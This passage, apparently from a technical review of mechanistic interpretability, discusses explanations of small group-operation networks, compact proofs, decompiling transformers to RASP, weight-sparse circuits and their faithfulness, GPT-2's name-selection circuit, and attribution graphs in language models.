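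|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the weights for the two permutations | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one permutation's contribution | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The improvement with absolute values is the most useful result, because the matrix account gave no reason to expect it. Stander and colleagues also explained why much of the earlier evidence looked convincing. Counting the cosets that two permutations share gives scores that correlate with the traces of the matrices, so a network could produce the predicted pattern without multiplying matrices.

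In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. The networks learn a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For permutations of four items, these vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that every corner lands where a corner was before. A neuron's weights encode how far along one direction a particular corner ends up. Permutations that send that corner to the same place form a coset, so they get the same value.

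### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the three accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it has some minimum accuracy by a calculation on its weights, without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

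A compact proof has to assume that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out take their worst possible values, whereas causal scrubbing uses values from real inputs. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the calculation checks the explanation against the network's actual weights, but it can produce a guarantee too low to be useful.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, and then copies the number with the most weight. The task has about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison.

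| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's pathways and check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further but lowers the guarantee considerably. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that more closely fitted the simplified account of attention.

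The main obstacle is that the network differs from the explanation in small ways that follow no known pattern. Suppose there are 100 errors of size 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be around 1, but a proof that assumes nothing about how they combine has to allow for 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the proof will fail even though the network is almost always right. Errors also multiply when they pass through several sets of weights. In one case, Gross and colleagues' worst-case estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical cases instead of proofs.

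Wu and colleagues used their account to construct a proof of accuracy for networks that combine permutations of five items. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. This favours their account, although someone else might have found a better proof from the earlier ones. The guarantee was lower for the other 55 per cent of networks, which can mean either that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof underestimates the accuracy.

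Wu and colleagues also describe a proof by Yip and others for modular addition. It treats the neurons as approximating the area under a curve by adding up many thin slices, a more exact account of how the neurons handle the sines and cosines. The proof can bound the network's error in time proportional to the network's size.

### Limits on applying this to larger networks

Stander and colleagues point out that they had a small network, every possible input, and a task that mathematicians had studied in depth, but still needed extensive work to find out why their conclusions differed from an earlier group's. Researchers recognised the circles and cosets because they already knew the mathematics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to summarise a legal document or judge whether a joke is funny.

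Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and covered a network with a single circuit, whereas larger models combine many. An explanation of one network also may not fully apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same permutation task and found that the type and number of representations each network learned depended on its random starting weights.

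Some of the findings extend to other small networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the rotation algorithm in a network that reads its input one item at a time, and changes the weights to confirm that the frequencies matter. But a familiar representation in a large model can be misleading, as Feucht and colleagues found with the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B.

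## Extracting programs from networks

Two newer approaches rely less on researchers recognising familiar mathematics than the work on modular addition did. One uses a fixed procedure to convert a trained network into a program, then shortens the program. The other changes the training so that the finished network has few enough connections for a person to follow.

### A language for transformers

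RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror the steps of a transformer. Theorists use it to study which tasks transformers can learn, and a tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a RASP program from a trained transformer is harder, because ordinary training doesn't start from a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, called decompiling.

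Their dialect of RASP begins with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Four operations produce everything else:

- Select gives a score to pairs of positions, such as a high score wherever two positions hold the same token.
- Aggregate turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable over that position and all earlier ones.
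- An element-wise operation applies a function to the variables at each position separately.
- Project turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Select and aggregate together act as an attention head, and element-wise operations act as a layer of neurons. For example, a program can find the most frequent letter in a string by averaging the token variable over all positions and choosing the letter with the largest share. For "abacab", the shares are 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for c, so the answer is a.

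### From sixteen million lines to three

Huang and colleagues first translate the network into a program that computes exactly the same thing. A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running sum, so the sum at any point consists of separate contributions. One comes from the token itself, another from tokens that the first head copied, another from tokens that passed through two heads in turn, and so on. The translation gives each contribution its own variable and multiplies together the weights along each path. For an attention head, the result is often a table with a row and a column for every token, so a researcher can look up how strongly a "5" attends to a "6".

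Layer normalisation gets in the way of this separation. It subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions at once. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant factor can stand in for the division with almost no effect on the network's behaviour:

(x − mean) / (standard deviation) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

Here γ and β are learned weights, and γ′ is the constant factor. The paper proves that if the replacement is exact, the program and the network give the same output on every input.

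The program is far too long to read. In a network with four layers of four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables available to it. The last layer alone needs 4 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 16 million, of these lines, out of 16,201,616 lines in the whole program.

The second stage searches for a short part of the program that behaves like the whole:

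1. Pruning attaches an adjustable gate to the inputs of each operation. Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the network's. A constant replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. The method starts with large groups of lines, so it never has to write out all 16 million.
2. The method tries to split each element-wise function into simpler functions of one variable. It then tries to replace these with operations from a library, such as "keep only the largest entry".
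3. It tries to replace the tables in the select and project lines with standard ones, such as "same token" or "previous position". If none fits, it simplifies the numbers in the table and leaves the reading to a person.

Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. They choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90 per cent. This requirement is stricter for long answers, because a single different token makes the whole input a mismatch. If answers had 50 tokens and errors were independent, the program would have to agree with the network on about 99.8 per cent of tokens to reach 90 per cent.

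Pruning reduced the program for finding the most frequent letter from 16,201,616 lines to three. A smaller network for the same task started with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent three-line program.

### A program for copying a list

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Its extracted program has the same two main steps as an induction head. The program labels each position with the token just before it, then finds the position labelled with the current token and outputs the token at that position.

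Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has copied the first two numbers after a separator:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token just before | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token is the last 23. The only position with 23 in the second row holds a 6, so the program outputs 6. Special rules output the first number after the separator and an end marker when nothing is left to copy. The procedure found the two main steps without anyone proposing them. The program also covers lists of different lengths, whereas a circuit diagram would need an arrow from every position where the matching number might be.

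Other programs needed more human interpretation. In the sorting program, the select table gives the most weight to the next larger number in the list. If there is no larger number, the weights spread over many numbers, and a later step turns that flat pattern into the end marker. Huang and colleagues found no library operation for this step and worked out what it does by feeding it sample inputs.

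The program for brackets nested up to four deep has to count brackets, but aggregate only produces averages. It uses the start marker's share of the string as a unit, since the marker occurs once. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The shares of opening and closing brackets differ by one unit, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket if the difference is below four units, and allows the string to end only if the difference is zero.

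### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained small networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. They then tested the networks on inputs of up to 150 tokens, because earlier theory linked the ability to handle longer inputs to the existence of a short RASP program. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule.

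| | Tasks where the network handled longer inputs | Programs extracted | Tasks where it did not | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three unsuccessful algorithmic problems were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and telling whether a string contains an even number of ones.

These counts are for the network that handled longer inputs best on each task, out of many with different settings. Ordinary training runs were less predictable. When the group trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, all ten yielded programs for sorting, but only one did for counting from one number to another. Whether a network yielded a program was also less closely tied to how well it handled longer inputs. In one task, two networks yielded programs although none of the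 ten handled longer inputs well. In another, all ten handled longer inputs, but three yielded no program.

The group sees the failures as a finding about transformers, since a network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on shortcuts that no short program can express. One result gives this some support: most of the networks that had failed needed a large share of their connections even when layer normalisation was left intact. Erratic behaviour on long inputs could still have caused some of the failures, so the group tried again with six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths, and required the programs to match them only at those lengths. Three of the six now yielded programs, and the other three still failed badly.

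But a failed extraction doesn't show that a network has no short algorithm. Five networks for formal languages handled longer inputs perfectly, and extraction failed only because a constant factor could not replace their layer normalisation. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs, so there is clearly a short program for depth three too. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason, though they think this is uncommon.

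The repeated runs also show that different parts of a network can implement the same algorithm. The ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task had seven different circuits after pruning, but all gave the same program. By contrast, seven networks that copied strings without repeated pairs of symbols gave four different programs.

Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short RASP program, because it has learned too many things. They suggest, but haven't tested, that it might contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are a hint of this.

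### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to read by forcing most of its weights to be zero. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

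This method limits how many connections exist, whereas sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily mix unrelated concepts or share one concept with many other neurons.

The group then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The circuits are made of nodes, each of which is a single neuron, a single entry in an attention head's query, key or value, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the running sum. The group used training to choose which nodes to keep, balancing the loss on the task against the number of nodes, and fixed every other node at its average activation. The target loss was 0.15, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent.

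### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. After print("hello, the model therefore has to choose the double mark. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. The opening parenthesis and quotation mark form one token. Its entries in the running sum differ between single and double marks.
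2. Two neurons in the first layer read these entries. One writes a positive number to channel 985 of the running sum for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other writes to channel 460, with a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses channel 985 as its key. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and passes over the text in between.
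4. The head uses channel 460 as its value, which it copies to the final token. A positive number raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative number raises the score of a single one.

The circuit does the task almost perfectly when every other node is fixed at its average. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damages performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore calls the circuit's connections both sufficient and necessary. OpenAI also found that, on ordinary code, replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as switching off the query and key, so treating the query as constant is a reasonable simplification.

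The description covers only this task. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model wrongly close a flat list with two.

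Gao and colleagues got the model to make both mistakes. The mistake with long lists occurred in the pruned model, the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit with a low loss, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that the group hadn't used to find it.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary (dense) model with similar training loss. Removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable.

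A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because current chips multiply large, solid blocks of numbers and save little work when zeros are scattered among them. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

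They would prefer to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translations between its activations and those of a dense model. They then changed the sparse model's quotation-mark node from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single mark. In a different task, a similar change to represent a line as beginning with "while" instead of "return" had a weaker effect.

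The group admits that its circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early results, circuits performed much worse when the omitted nodes took values from other inputs than when they were fixed at their averages. Values with the same meaning were interchangeable for only some of the tasks.

### Readable but unfaithful circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits in two of three tasks, and less consistently in the third. The circuits looked readable. Drori then tested whether the circuits described the original models, and found four kinds of problem.

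The first came from a nonsense task. A model that normally continues "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" had to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. That circuit was larger than the one for the real task, which needed about 10 nodes, but it was still small enough to be mistaken for something the model had learned.

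Pruning could also change how a model did a real task. Before pruning, an attention head in one model attended from the last word back to the name. Afterwards, the same head attended equally to every word. The pruned model still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. Anyone who read the pruned circuit would miss the original model's step for finding the name.

Pruning also changed what individual nodes represented. One node had a positive activation on male names in the original model and a negative activation on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model would be wrong for the original.

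The fourth test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning sentences always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by using the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and in such sentences the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many of those found only the second rule. As with fur and nose in the dog-and-cat network, the examples used to choose the explanation could not distinguish the two rules.

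Layer normalisation may be part of the cause. Deleting nodes shrinks the activations, so normalisation scales up what remains, and a few minor contributions can then determine the answer. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They handled the same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another, so this correction isn't enough.

Drori limits the criticism to pruning, and says that the results are little evidence about whether training with few weights is worthwhile. An important difference from the original experiments is that Drori set the omitted nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, but would have required about 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". One commenter, apparently from the original team, was surprised by the smaller circuits and reported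 that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The commenter also found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

Another commenter had seen similar failures elsewhere and blamed effects that cancel out, a problem Chan and colleagues had also described for causal scrubbing. Pruning can keep a node that raises the score of "is" and delete the one that offsets it. The commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to switch back on. Here it would restore the deleted node, and the circuit would fail. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

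These results weaken the case for any circuit supported mainly by its small size and low loss. The bracket explanation has better support, because it predicted a mistake that the complete model made. Huang and colleagues' programs also face a stricter test than Drori's circuits did, because the pruned programs have to match the network's own outputs, including its errors on long inputs, and not just give the right answers to a task. But a program chosen for matching the network's outputs could still compute them differently.

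### Describing single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter in many others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied single weights across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. For example, a function might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

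To test a function f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f says it matters:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where f holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculate a second figure, the inverse, in the same way but with the weight active only where f does not hold. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0001 when the weight is active just where f holds, and by 0.00095 when it is active everywhere else, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.05, and the score is 0.9.

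A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half the text. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "always", which would score perfectly. A function that picks 40 per cent of positions at random would score about 0.4.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the best description of each weight on text that the language model hadn't seen. The strictest test used ten separate samples and required a description to do reliably well across them. The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights with a description that passed.

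| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The new text matters most for the dense models, where nearly all the apparent successes disappear. Neurons may be usable units in such models, as Arora and colleagues argue, but single weights mostly are not. The headline figure also depends on the test. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the study, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures match the results for one new sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

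The descriptions can include detail that a neuron's label omits. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. However, a description only specifies when a weight matters, and an algorithm must also specify what the weight contributes in those cases.

Some weights may fail only because the descriptions are too simple. Most of the functions use a single token, and none tracks information over a long passage. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. When the function could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

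## Explaining behaviours of language models

Researchers can't check every input or start from a known rule when the input is ordinary text, as they could with small arithmetic networks. They usually choose one narrow behaviour of a language model, write sentences that require it, and try to explain only that behaviour.

### Choosing a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

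Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from one head to one later part of the model with the signal that head sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much this reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads.

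| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |
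| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The early heads mostly pass on a location, so a more accurate version of step 2 would be "avoid the place where the repeated name first stood". When the group corrupted the information about where the first "John" stood, the right name's lead fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they corrupted the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of corrupting those heads.

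The last two rows of the table have no counterpart in the algorithm. The backup heads were a surprise, because removing all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

### Three tests of the circuit

Let F(C) be the right name's average lead when everything outside circuit C stays at its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and let M be the whole model. Wang and colleagues set three tests:

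- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** removing any set of heads K from both should leave them alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once some other heads are gone.

The completeness test is needed because of heads like the backup name movers. A circuit without them could score well on faithfulness, but it would fail if someone removed the name movers, while the full model would still work.

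The model's lead was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's lead. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1 per cent of the lead. In the completeness test, the circuit and the model had similar leads when the group removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximise the difference found sets whose removal made the two leads differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead.

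A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's lead, closer than the full circuit did, but it failed the completeness test more easily. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have chosen the worse explanation.

If the model follows this algorithm and finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should struggle when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model detects duplicates, but little evidence of which heads do so. The group also accepts that someone could have thought of these sentences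 without knowing the circuit.

### Changing the test

The score of 87 per cent depends on how the group removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They cut connections between heads instead of replacing whole heads, used values from a single other sentence instead of averages, and made the replacements at every word instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores below zero and others above 100 per cent. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

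The result even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the right name leads by 1 and 5 on two sentences in the model, and by 2 and 4 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives 3/3, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 200 and 80 per cent, which average to 140 per cent. The original study averaged first, which hides how much the circuit and the model differ on individual sentences.

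Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with their average over sentences about people preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

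- The circuit should do better than the model on about half the sentences and worse on the other half.
- With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection added for comparison.

Two networks compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The circuit for choosing names failed all three, and about 20 per cent of its connections could be removed with little effect. It passed an easier test by being more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The 26 heads are clearly a special part of the model, but they don't make up the whole mechanism, and they include unnecessary parts.

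### The model's mistakes

The model gets nearly all the sentences right, so an average score over them shows little about whether a circuit reproduces its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the sentences the model got right separately from those it got wrong. With averages as replacements, the 26-head circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two possible names at random would have reproduced half the errors, whereas the circuit usually gave the correct name instead.

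The original circuit failed to reproduce most of the model's errors because it left out heads that helped cause them. Zhang's group restored selected heads at particular words, 63 additions in all, and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 75 per cent of these errors, up from 14 per cent, while its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell by less than half a percentage point. In one sentence, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit's answer switched from "Sara" to "Courtney", the model's choice. The three-step algorithm is a better explanation of how GPT-2 small gets answers right than of what the model will do on a given sentence.

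### Other sentences and other training runs

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the task, for example by adding a third person or changing the syntax. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. For the task of choosing names, they compared 21 pairs of variants across three models. In three pairs, both circuits worked on each other's sentences; in 14, only one did; and in four, neither did.

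They also showed that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 would match the full model, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on recalling which object was in which box, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the examples by which parts of the model they depend on before looking for circuits.

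Retraining a model can change its circuit even when the task stays the same. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with those from a sentence with a different answer, and required the model to switch to that answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest set had three heads in GPT-2 small, but two in each of five models with the same design and different random seeds.

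Ten training runs of another model, Pythia-160m, differed only in their random seed, and all were 91 to 99 per cent accurate. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set found for the last had five. The circuit could also change during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of sentences on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent.

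These counts cover only the heads that deliver the answer, so all the models could still use something like the three steps. But an explanation that names particular heads may apply to only one trained copy of a model.

### Circuits made of features

Attention heads are large units that can do several jobs, so researchers have also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) re-examined how GPT-2 small selects names and found features that matched several of the classes of heads, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods divide the model into different units.

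Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a way to find such circuits automatically. They compare two sentences that need different answers, such as "The girl that the teacher sees", which needs "has", and "The girls that the teacher sees", which needs "have". Testing every feature by a separate swap would take too long, so they estimate the effect of each swap:

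effect ≈ (change in the output per unit of activation) × (activation on the second sentence − activation on the first)

If the output changes by 0.4 per unit of a feature's activation, and that activation would fall from 2 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.4 × (−1.5) = −0.6. The circuit keeps the features with large estimates. It also includes error nodes, which contain whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

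In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. However, the comparison is uneven because an error node can carry far more information than a neuron. Arora and colleagues also later found neurons to be as sparse as such features.

The circuits suggest an algorithm with two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the start and end of a relative clause such as "that the teacher sees" help to carry the subject's number past the clause. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues used a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one of 223 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Each preserved only 21 per cent of its model's performance, so most of the behaviour lies outside the labelled circuits.

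The labels were still useful for removing an unwanted cue. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could rely on gender alone. They found the classifier's circuit, had a person judge from the labels which features were irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. The classifier then generalised better to biographies in which gender did not predict profession.

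The usual remedies need examples that separate the two clues, such as biographies of male nurses, but this one did not. It also worked without an account of how the remaining features combine, because it was enough to know what the features represent and that the classifier uses them.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which explain single answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time one of its commercial models. The method has five steps:

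1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what enters a layer's neurons and predicts what that layer and later ones will add to the running sum. Putting its features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model.
2. Run one prompt. Add error nodes so that the replacement matches the original exactly, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt.
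3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the attention and normalisation fixed, the input to feature t is a plain sum, Σ aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of an earlier node s and wₛₜ is the weight between them.
4. Draw the contributions as arrows, delete those with little influence on the answer, label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

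Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This shows that later parts of the model use whichever state these features represent to find the capital.

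The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even successful graphs contain unlabelled error nodes, and they can't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In July 2025, Anthropic described a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, another Anthropic paper from that month, examined how a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output through the wrong mechanism.

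A graph also covers only one prompt, which can be misleading, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows. The replication used GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier researchers had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

The strongest feature behind the answer "18" usually activates on later dates in a text, including one in Roman numerals, but the label "later year" doesn't describe its effect well. When Goodfire tested about 100 starting years, the feature promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could therefore favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. The researchers had selected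 all these features because they mattered for 1711. A rule for every year would have to describe how many such features work together, and one graph can't show that.

### Three accounts of addition

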